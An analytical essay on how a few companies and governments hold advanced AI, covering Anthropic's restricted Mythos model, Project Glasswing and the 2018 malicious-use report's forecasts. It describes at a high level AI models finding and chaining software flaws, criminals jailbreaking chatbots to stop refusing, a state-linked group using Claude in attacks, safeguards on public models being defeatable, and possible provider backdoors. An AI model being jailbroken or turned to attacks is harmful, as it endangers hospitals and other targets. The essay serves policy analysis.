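# The concentration of advanced AI in a few companies and governments, and its security trade-offs

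## What it means for a few to hold advanced AI

A few companies, most of them American, build the most capable AI systems, and many other organisations, such as hospitals, rely on those companies for protection without dealing with them directly. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from the public. Roughly 50 organisations, mostly large technology and security firms, got access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own software before attackers found the same flaws. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, a hospital executive complained that hospitals appeared to be missing from the list. UNC Health, a hospital network in North Carolina, was working with software vendors that were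 using the new models to prepare updates, and was warning its clinical staff that systems might go down for maintenance at shorter notice than usual. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations in June, some of them in healthcare. Most of the world's hospitals could still expect protection only indirectly, through other organisations that had access.

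Keeping an advanced AI model in few hands makes it harder for criminals and hostile states to get hold of it. It also leaves everyone else relying on the company that has the model to guard it, to keep helping them, and not to use its position against them.

### Holders and what they hold

A *holder* is a company or government that controls an advanced AI system and decides who may use it. A *steward* is a holder that is supposed to do this on other people's behalf. Control can be split, as it was in June 2026 when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two of its newest models. For a while, the company ran the systems and the government decided who could use them.

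Most of the relevant capabilities are *dual-use*, meaning they can be used for both protection and harm. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same work whether the finder wants to fix it or exploit it. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about their first two months. In Anthropic's own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos wrote a working attack on a publicly known Windows flaw in 31 minutes. That speed is a particular problem for hospitals, which tend to install fixes late because they cannot easily take clinical systems offline.

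*Concentration of capability* means that a few holders have AI systems that others cannot match or quickly reproduce. For security, the natural measure of "quickly" is the time defenders need to find flaws, repair them and update their systems. A three-month lead is short for a business plan but very long for a hospital running software with unrepaired flaws.

Concentration of advanced AI capabilities is different from market concentration, which is about sales. The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000. If five AI companies each have a fifth of all sales, the index is five times 20 squared, or 2,000. It is 2,000 whether the five models are equally good or one can find security flaws that the other four will miss for the next eight months. In the second case, one company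 can break into, or protect, systems that the others cannot for those eight months. Conversely, a company might win 90 percent of sales with a more convenient app while its rivals' models match its own in every dangerous skill.

Real concentration figures also don't measure how far ahead the best model is. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the concentration index for use of the leading models near 1,150. About nine equal firms would produce that value, which is well under the 1,800 at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which counts business ties between companies instead of sales, gets the equivalent of about 28 equal players in AI models.

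*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether today's lead in AI will last depends on what one measures. Suppose a leader's effective computing power quadruples every year, while a follower's only doubles because it benefits from better chips and methods but never raises its budget. After five years the leader has 32 times as much. On any score with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly on a fixed test, both end up near the ceiling and the gap shrinks towards zero. Without a ceiling, the gap can persist. If ability grows with the logarithm of computing power, the leader's margin widens by the same amount each year. Growth with the logarithm of that logarithm, which is much slower, is the dividing line between margins that widen and margins that shrink, and there the margin settles at a constant.

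It is unclear which case applies to cybersecurity. If a program contains a limited number of exploitable flaws, followers will eventually find them all and the leader will lose its advantage in that program. If a better model can always find an attack that the previous one missed, there is no ceiling. The mathematics also concerns the long run, so a gap that eventually closes may still be large in the months when somebody attacks.

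Access to advanced AI can be widespread even when control of it is concentrated. OpenAI serves around a billion people, but it alone controls its public models and can change or remove them for all those users at once. Concentration of political power means that a few people can make decisions that bind everyone else. A company with a leading model doesn't necessarily have this power, and a government can have it without a leading model of its own, as the order to Anthropic illustrates. Whether the holder of a leading model could use it to gain political power, or in the extreme case to seize power, is a separate question.

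### Four ways of holding a capability

A company or government that holds an advanced AI model can keep it for internal use only. It can offer *trusted access*, which lets vetted users reach the model's dangerous capabilities through the holder's servers. It can offer *central access*, which lets everyone use the model through those servers, usually with safeguards that block risky requests. Or it can publish *open weights*, the model's trained parameters, which anyone can then download, run and alter. The choice determines whether the holder can still monitor how the model is used, stop particular uses and withdraw access.

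| Way of holding | See | Stop | Take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | All use by its own staff, if it keeps records | Any use | Nothing is out, short of theft |
| Trusted access | Who the users are, what they ask and what they get | One request, one user or everyone | Access, but not results already delivered |
| Central access for all | Requests and answers, often without knowing who is behind an account | The same, as far as its filters recognise misuse | Access, but not results already delivered |
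| Open weights | Downloads from its own site, at most | Nothing on other people's machines | Nothing; it can only withhold the next version |

Keeping a model for internal use gives the holder the most control and outsiders the least. Outsiders get no direct protection from the model and may not know it exists.

Trusted access gives developers real control, but users give up some privacy. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for the company's restricted model as of November 2026, organisations must pass a verification programme, and by default Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to check for misuse. The company is preparing an alternative in which automated monitoring runs on records stored with the customer. OpenAI likewise gives unrestricted use of its models for cybersecurity only to vetted researchers, government partners and companies. Access can also have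 several levels. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes three settings for cyber defenders: promote access, manage it, or deny it by default. The choice depends on how capable the model is and on how mature and how critical the defender is.

The same model can be both restricted and public. Claude Mythos 5.2, which is limited to vetted users, and Claude Fable 5.2, which is public, share the same underlying model. Fable's safeguards block or limit its performance in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology, so anyone who defeated them would have roughly what the vetted users have, without being vetted. In June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release at this level of capability. A week later, it judged its new guardrails sufficient and released the first Fable model.

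Safeguards do little to protect open-weight models from misuse, because a user who can alter a model's parameters can also train it to stop refusing requests.

### Why there are few holders

The plainest reason is computing power, or *compute*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, counts it in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

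| Developer | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

With one million of these chips, a developer could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. The five middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock in operation at 12 to 16 million, depending on how long chips wait between sale and use, and concludes that the five together probably had less than half. The rest is used for other work, such as selecting what appears in social media feeds. The scarce resource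 is therefore a million chips available to a single developer.

Holding advanced AI takes money and very large data centres. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The top firms also hire a rising share of the AI specialists who change jobs, according to *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026).

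The developers depend on a few suppliers, and a newcomer with money and talent would still have to wait for supplies from the same companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and Anthropic has agreed to rent an entire data centre from its competitor SpaceXAI. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Supply is even more concentrated further up the chain. Akimitsu's index reaches 8,100 for the advanced packaging that joins the parts of an AI chip, where one firm does close to 90 percent of the work. It reaches the maximum of 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips, because only one company makes them.

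Compute is only a rough guide to who holds the best systems. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American developers so far, but it describes the leading Chinese laboratories as globally competitive despite their smaller resources. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail closed ones by months. A fair count of leading developers in late 2026 is therefore five by compute and somewhat more by model quality. The count can be temporarily lower for a particular dangerous skill. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, which implies that few had them then.

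### Four things that can go wrong

Any arrangement in which many rely on a few who hold a dangerous capability can fail in at least four ways. Each can be used to test the arguments for and against the arrangement.

The capability may leak if a thief copies the weights, a vetted user passes on access, or an outsider gets round the safeguards. When Mythos appeared, an industry group for health-sector security cited Cobalt Strike as a precedent, TechTarget reported. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program for testing a network's defences by attacking it, but criminals obtained it and now use it for real attacks. Better security helps prevent leaks, but it doesn't stop a rival from building a similar model independently.

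People who rely on a holder of advanced AI for protection can lose it without having done anything wrong. The holder may go bankrupt, raise its prices, change its terms or obey an order. When the US government suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company apologised to customers for the disruption. It later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

A *shared fault* is a single cause that makes several apparently separate defences fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that when essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure, their failures may become correlated. Suppose three vendors check three layers of a hospital's network, and each overlooks a certain kind of flaw one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three overlook it one time in a thousand. If all three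 use the same AI model and the blind spot lies in the model, they all overlook it one time in ten, so the three layers protect against this flaw no better than one would.

Lastly, the holder may abuse its position. It could refuse to protect a competitor, spy on those it protects, or use the capability for its own attacks. Monitoring makes trusted access safer by recording requests to a model so that the holder can catch misuse. A dishonest holder could use those records as a list of targets, because a security team's requests may describe weaknesses it has not yet repaired.

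A measure that helps with one of these problems often makes another worse. Keeping a model for internal use prevents leaks through customers, but it gives outsiders no protection and makes abuse hardest to notice. Releasing the weights openly removes the danger that access will be withdrawn, since nobody can recall a downloaded copy, but it also gives attackers the capability on the first day. If thousands of organisations download the same model, they still share any fault in it.

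## What the 2018 malicious-use report forecast about reliance on large technology companies

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) examined how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to harm others over the next five years. It predicted that many people would rely on large technology companies for protection, which would give those companies more power. At the time, AI systems were still much worse than human experts at breaking into software. The report's 26 authors included academics from Oxford, Cambridge, Yale and Stanford, and staff of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. Two others, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, were then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic.

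The report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Of the 36 participants, seven worked at OpenAI, Microsoft, Google or Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. After talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, small groups discussed possible attacks and then possible defences. Some participants stayed for the second day and voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and feasible. The report also draws on later research and sorts the threats into three domains. Digital security concerns attacks on computer systems, and physical security concerns attacks on people and infrastructure, for example with drones. Political security concerns a society's ability to discuss public matters freely and truthfully, which surveillance and disinformation can undermine.

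*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* gives no probabilities for its forecasts. It considers technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years, and illustrates the forecasts with short stories. In one, a cleaning robot slips in among a ministry's own robots of the same make, recognises the finance minister and explodes. The report warns that its scenarios are not definitive forecasts and that its authors disagreed on many points.

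The forecasts are hard to grade because they don't include probabilities. The Brier score, a common grading method, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gave an 80 percent chance to something that then happened gets a penalty of 0.04. Words like "likely" can't be scored this way. Readers can only check whether the predicted events happened, roughly when, and whether they happened for the reasons given in the report.

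Most of their reasons concern cost. A fraudster can send one crude message to a million people, or research a single victim and write a convincing message tailored to that person, which is called spear phishing. The second method works better but takes skilled labour. Suppose a tailored message costs $20 of work, and one in a hundred brings in $1,000. Each message earns $10 on average, so the fraudster loses money. If software can write an equally good message for ten cents, the average profit is $9.90 per message, and people who were never worth the trouble become targets. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to have this effect on many kinds of attack. Ordinary people would then need protection that only valuable targets had needed before.

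### Why protection would come from the largest companies

In the chapter "Strategic Analysis", Brundage and colleagues consider who would get good defences once AI-assisted attacks were common. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A well-coordinated organisation can adopt some defences on its own, and will do so as soon as they work and are worth the money. Governments and major corporations have the most to lose, so they protect themselves early.
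2. Most potential victims are in a weaker position. They include individuals, small firms, poorer states and companies that are slow to adopt new technology.
3. These victims need defences that come built into widely used products, which may take regulation, or that cost very little.
4. Cheap defences will most likely come from large technology companies, or from non-profit organisations such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.
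5. Where large companies supply the defences, customers find it harder to leave (lock-in), and data and power become more concentrated.

The report's main example is the spam filter. Google can use data from many people to improve one filter, and everyone who uses its email benefits. It would make little sense for each user to build a separate one. The example also suggests how the fifth step could work, although the report doesn't explain this. People who join for the protection supply data that improves it, which attracts more people and leaves smaller rivals further behind.

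Later in the chapter, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* says that technology and media giants may continue to become "technological safe havens of the masses". People would turn to these firms for protection because the firms can see attacks on a massive scale as they happen, and own the products and communication channels needed to respond. Carmakers and medical and defence companies would come under pressure to offer similar protection. People would deal less with small businesses and governments. Governments would be under pressure too, and could respond by controlling the digital infrastructure directly, working with the companies that own it, or regulating them.

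The report never compares technology companies with the military-industrial complex, meaning armed forces and their suppliers seen as a joint interest that influences public policy. Its closest reference is the mention of defence companies. Its historical comparisons are with other dual-use fields, such as cryptography, biotechnology and nuclear technology, and concern how to control dangerous knowledge, not the political influence of suppliers.

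The argument is strongest for online services. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* points out that a company like Google can protect many people online because it runs a key part of the network, whereas a drone can attack anywhere. The argument also depends on how general a defence is. A single tool that could authenticate any photograph, video or recording would be fairly easy to spread, but if every attack needs its own countermeasure, somebody has to keep paying specialists. That favours rich suppliers, which could include governments. The British and Canadian signals intelligence agencies had both released security tools to the public, though according to the report, rivalry between states would often discourage such releases.

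The fifth step needs more support than the chapter gives it. A free spam filter gives its supplier little power over people who can easily move to another email service. Protection gives a supplier power when no other supplier offers anything comparable, or when switching is too difficult.

### Central access and selective sharing

Brundage and colleagues also looked for ways to keep dangerous capabilities from attackers. This was difficult in 2018 because AI researchers routinely published their methods and code, and others could often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. The report suggested studying several alternatives to full openness, two of which would leave more control with a few organisations.

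*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* considered central access as one way to limit misuse. Customers use a system through its provider without receiving a copy, as they already did with services such as image recognition. The provider could limit how fast customers used a system, which would make mass spear phishing slower or more expensive, and could forbid malicious use in its terms, which would give it grounds for legal action. But an attacker might send the system many inputs, record its answers and use them to build a copy. Central access would also achieve little if the attacker could develop the same capability independently, and the report left open whether the technological gap would be large enough to prevent this.

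The other was selective sharing, in which a group of trusted organisations would share the most hazardous capabilities, such as those suited to automated hacking, among themselves. Members might need established security routines, or might have to accept random inspections by one another or by an agency they all trusted. The group would publish if it concluded that wider release would do no harm. Project Glasswing follows the same basic idea, but Anthropic chooses the members and monitors how they use the model, whereas the 2018 proposal would have let members inspect one another.

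Brundage and colleagues also warned against companies using fear of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when their real motive is competition, and they wrote that anyone who adopts new restrictions should explain them publicly.

### A threat outside the scope

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* gives its most direct warning about AI companies themselves in Appendix B, a list of questions for further research. The warning is that if a few organisations provide most AI services, there may be more potential for malicious use at those organisations, either by rogue insiders or with the organisation's approval. A provider could also build a backdoor, a hidden way of making a system misbehave, into a product without its users' knowledge. Some of the workshop's participants considered the concentration of power to be the biggest threat from AI. The workshop's confidentiality rule prevents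 outsiders from knowing who they were or whether any worked for the companies concerned.

The report mentions this view but does not pursue it, because it focuses on direct malicious use and excludes systemic threats. There was a good case for this narrow scope. Nobody had yet analysed the malicious use of AI comprehensively, and the report already runs to about 100 pages. Adding unemployment, arms races and corporate power would have made it unmanageable.

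However, the exclusion doesn't fit the report's definition of malicious use, which covers any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. A company that deliberately turns an AI system against its customers meets this definition. The report does exclude system-level threats, but those arise between actors who mean no harm, for example when competing laboratories neglect safety to get ahead. The report also discusses surveillance by authoritarian governments at some length, so abuse by a powerful holder of AI was within its scope when the holder was a state. On companies, the main text deals mostly with the power of media platforms to promote or bury content.

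The report's narrow scope suits a catalogue of attacks better than a comparison of defences, because some defences create new potential attackers. Central access to AI, for example, reduces the danger from outsiders but increases the danger from the provider, so it looks better than it should if one examines only the danger from outsiders. The main text acknowledges some drawbacks of centralisation, including lock-in and the greater damage when an attacker compromises a central system, but abuse by the provider comes up only in the appendix, about 35 pages after the proposal. The report recommended central access as a subject for research, not as a policy, and one of the questions it listed was how a user could tell whether a provider is malicious.

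### Other forecasts of the time

Others made similar forecasts, often with more emphasis on crime. In February 2019, 31 people from universities, business, the police and government ranked 18 possible AI-enabled crimes at a workshop that University College London's Dawes Centre for Future Crime helped to organise. They rated each crime on its harm, the criminal's gain, its feasibility and how hard it would be to defeat. The organisers then took the lower of two sums, harm plus gain and feasibility plus difficulty of defeat, so a crime could rank high only if it was both damaging and likely to succeed.

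Audio and video impersonation ranked first. The top group also included tailored phishing, large-scale blackmail, AI-written fake news, attacks on AI-controlled systems and the use of driverless vehicles as weapons. Autonomous attack drones were in the middle group, partly because physical barriers can often stop them. The organisers illustrated how hard a crime was to defeat with an example: it would be easy if a large technology company such as Google could quietly prevent it for everyone, and hard if every computer user in the world needed a biometric scanner.

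In November 2020, the security company Trend Micro, the United Nations' crime research institute (UNICRI) and the European Union's police agency (Europol) published *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*. They separated threats for which there was already evidence from speculation about the future. They found that the use of AI to improve malicious software was "still in its infancy" and that most examples were demonstrations by security researchers. So AI-assisted hacking by criminals had hardly begun almost three years into the five-year period of the 2018 forecasts.

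A more extreme version of the safe haven appears in a set of scenarios for 2025 that the World Economic Forum (2025) later reviewed. In "Trust us", digital insecurity nearly destroys the internet economy, and companies hand over their security to SafetyNet, an AI network that detects intrusions and repairs flaws in real time. The internet splits into a private but less secure part and a very secure but heavily monitored one. People who use the monitored part give up privacy in exchange for protection, as people do to a lesser extent with spam filters, which have to process their email.

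### How the forecasts have held up

The deadline for the 2018 forecasts is unclear. CSER's *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?* (2019), a follow-up from the Cambridge research centre that helped lead the project, gives a five-year period, which ended in 2023. The University of Cambridge (2018) publicised the forecasts as covering the next decade. The "Strategic Analysis" chapter, which predicts who would provide protection, covers the period after the first five years. Something that first happened in 2026 is therefore too late for the threat forecasts if they covered only five years, but not for the predictions about protection.

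The forecast about fraud has come true. Brundage and colleagues predicted tailored deception and chatbots that gain a victim's trust through long conversations. Maras (2026), in *AI Crime*, describes criminals getting commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT to help them create phishing websites and write scripts for investment fraud, in which they win the victim's trust before taking the money. Northumbria University's *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime* reports on a March 2025 workshop that discussed real AI-enabled crimes, some with losses of tens of millions of pounds. Individual cases can't show how much fraud AI has added overall or how far it has reduced the cost of each attempt.

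Automated hacking also arrived, but later than the report's five-year period suggested. In 2018, its authors knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed had Chinese state sponsorship had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. The model did most of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic announced a more capable model, Mythos, the following spring.

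One scenario in the 2018 report anticipated the order of events well. In it, new AI methods for finding software flaws first improve the security of major corporations and parts of Western governments. After a year or two, organised criminals adopt the same methods and infect hundreds of millions of devices with ransomware, which locks people's data until they pay. Up-to-date computers mostly resist the attack, but older phones, laptops and household devices don't. Glasswing resembles the first part of this scenario. Criminals could get such methods sooner than in the scenario if other companies catch up as quickly as Anthropic expected. The damage will depend largely on how many flaws defenders can repair before then and how many devices never get the repairs.

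Brundage and colleagues were partly right about attacks on AI systems themselves. They expected attackers to make these systems fail, for example by changing a few pixels in an image of a stop sign so that a driverless car misreads it. In the fraud cases that Maras describes, criminals instead wanted a chatbot that worked well but no longer refused their requests, and they got it through jailbreaking and carefully worded instructions. Brundage and colleagues had also asked how well the provider of a central service could recognise malicious use, a question that matters even more for public models such as Fable, which depend on their safeguards.

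Forged media also spread, and not only as fake recordings of politicians, which were the 2018 report's main concern. The report also noted that people had already begun to put other people's faces into pornographic videos. Northumbria University describes crimes in which offenders further trained generative models to produce sexual images of children. A provider has some chance of preventing this while it controls access to the model, but almost none once the weights are public. The effect of forgeries on politics is harder to measure, since millions of people can watch a fake video without changing how they vote.

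The forecasts of physical attacks remain unconfirmed. The more distinctive prediction was that AI would allow one person or a small group to cause damage on a scale that used to require many people. Evidence for it would have to come from attacks by such groups in which software did work that would otherwise have needed more pilots or more skill. More drone attacks wouldn't be enough to confirm the forecasts, because the Islamic State group was already using piloted drones as weapons before 2018, and the use of autonomous drones by armies wouldn't be enough either.

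"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" correctly predicted that developers and governments would increasingly restrict access to powerful AI as the dangers became more obvious. In 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, and the US government restricted access through its suspension order. The report also expressed doubt that restrictions would fully work, partly because well-resourced attackers could steal what others kept secret. Other developers have also built similar capabilities independently, so restricting one company's model may only delay their spread.

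The report's prediction about reliance on large technology companies was also largely right. Glasswing came close to what it forecast, with well-resourced organisations protecting themselves early and others, including most hospitals, getting protection through the products they use. The report didn't describe the extra layer of AI developers above the technology giants. In 2018, Google both built the spam filter and delivered it to the user, whereas in 2026 a hospital's software vendor may itself depend on an AI developer.

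There is less evidence that providing protection has locked customers in or given the companies lasting power. Some vetted defenders can use OpenAI instead of Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues expected governments to come under pressure to protect their citizens from malicious AI, possibly by taking control of digital infrastructure. In the June 2026 suspension, however, a government used its control to cut defenders off from two of the most capable models available.

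## The case for keeping dangerous capabilities with a few defenders

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that defenders could use it before attackers had anything comparable. The time during which defenders have a capability and attackers do not is the defenders' *head start*. The argument for restricting access in order to create one has four premises:

1. In many hands, the capability would do grave harm.
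2. Its holders can limit access to it, at least for a time.
3. Defenders can use that time to remove the weaknesses that attackers would exploit.
4. The organisations with access will in fact use it for this purpose.

If all four hold, a temporary restriction makes almost everyone safer, including people who never get access. The argument works best where defenders can remove a weakness for good, as when programmers fix a flaw in a web browser. A head start helps much less against dangers like engineered viruses, because nobody can make the human body immune to all of them. In such cases, the same reasoning leads to restrictions with no end date.

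### How much harm many hands could do

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the strongest theoretical version of the argument in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks it is mostly luck that humanity hasn't drawn one so far.

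Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A real nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which take a large industrial effort to produce. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had discovered an easier way to release the energy of the atom, such as sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Anyone could then have destroyed a city with household materials, and no government could have kept glass, metal and batteries away from everyone.

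The more people or groups have such a weapon, the more likely it is that at least one will use it. Suppose each has a one in 10,000 chance of using it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one uses it in a given year is about 0.1 percent if ten have it and about 63 percent if 10,000 do.

Bostrom concludes that a black ball would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless states became much better at preventing crimes by individuals and at cooperating with one another. He considers what prevention might require, including a device that everyone would wear so that the authorities could watch them continuously. He doesn't recommend building this system now, and he acknowledges that a tyrant could use it.

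The thought experiment shows why a capability might be too dangerous to spread, and how hard it can be to contain. Restricting access works only when the capability is difficult to create, because a list of approved users does not stop people who can build the weapon at home.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that this is true of advanced AI. They compare AI chips to enriched uranium, since both are physical, essential and hard to make. Under their nonproliferation plan, states would track the most advanced chips through licences and inspections, and chips could carry software that disables them if they are smuggled abroad. Developers would guard their models' weights and block dangerous requests from the public, but allow them from verified researchers.

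Hendrycks and colleagues also propose a rule for deciding which dual-use technologies to restrict. If a technology helps defenders more than attackers, it should spread widely. If it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe, states should limit it. They consider it debatable whether to restrict technologies that help attackers more but cause only local harm. The ability to attack power grids and water systems falls into the restricted class because operators may leave flaws unrepaired for years. Some can't interrupt the service, and others use software whose developer has gone out of business. Software that receives frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient. The same AI model can attack all of these targets, so how the rule classifies its capabilities depends on the target.

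Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small pariah states, but they reject a US project to monopolise the most advanced AI because they expect that China would sabotage it. They also think that protecting model weights from a superpower's spies would take years and drive away foreign researchers.

Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison with uranium is weakest after a developer has finished training a model. Training takes an enormous number of chips, but running the finished model takes far fewer, and anyone who has the weights can copy them. Controls on chips therefore do little once somebody publishes a dangerous model. For this reason, they also want states to agree that nobody may release the weights of a model with an expert virologist's skills.

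Hacking is a less extreme danger than easy nukes. Anthropic's announcement estimated that cybercrime costs the world perhaps $500 billion a year, a large total made up of many separate losses that societies survive. The worry is that AI will let people hack without skill. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on two simulated networks, where a successful attack takes many steps. Its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement over earlier models on these simulations. An April version of Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete both.

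### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme on 7 April. By then, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic, the model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take full control of a machine. Developers had fixed the flaws in all three examples by the time of the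 announcement.

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using it and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers.

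The organisations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had also received access. In August, the company added a fund of $35 million in credits to help open-source developers repair their code, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

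In October, Anthropic replaced the invitation list with an application process. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos models:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
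| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, building attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access. Anthropic reviews new applications for that tier with the US government. In every tier, it forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, and it may withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its rules.

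OpenAI took a similar approach. Within days of the Glasswing announcement, it said it would not release its own security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the general public. Its Daybreak programme also adds to the money available for finding flaws.

### How much defenders repaired

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) shows that finding flaws was no longer the hard part. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version. Both companies were working on their own code with paid staff.

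Open-source projects had a harder time. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic noted that its count probably missed some repairs, and that it was still early in the 90 days maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public. But it described the maintainers as overloaded, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

Five months later there was still a large gap. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software, at all levels of severity. On 2 November it stood as follows:

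| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Models flagged | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Outside firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed 629 flaws, about 12 percent of those Anthropic had reported and less than 2 percent of everything the models had flagged. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Users also have to install the fixes before they are protected.

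An outside check in late summer found further problems. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, compared Anthropic's headline count of 421 fixes with its detailed list, which showed only 202 (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious, but the maintainers agreed on only 51.3 percent. In 18 cases, somebody had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

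These figures support a narrower version of the premise about repair. Large companies can turn a head start into safer products, but the volunteers whose code many of those products rely on have too little time to do the same. Access to a better model doesn't solve that shortage of time. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for its business customers, those customers used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed by November from all of Anthropic's reports.

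### How long the head start lasts

Restricting one company's model stops working in practice once attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere. The most important alternatives are open-weight models, and attackers may not even need to remove the safeguards on these models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks.

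Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put the gap at about three months on 3 December. Raschka counted only closed models that the public can use, so the companies' unreleased models are further ahead.

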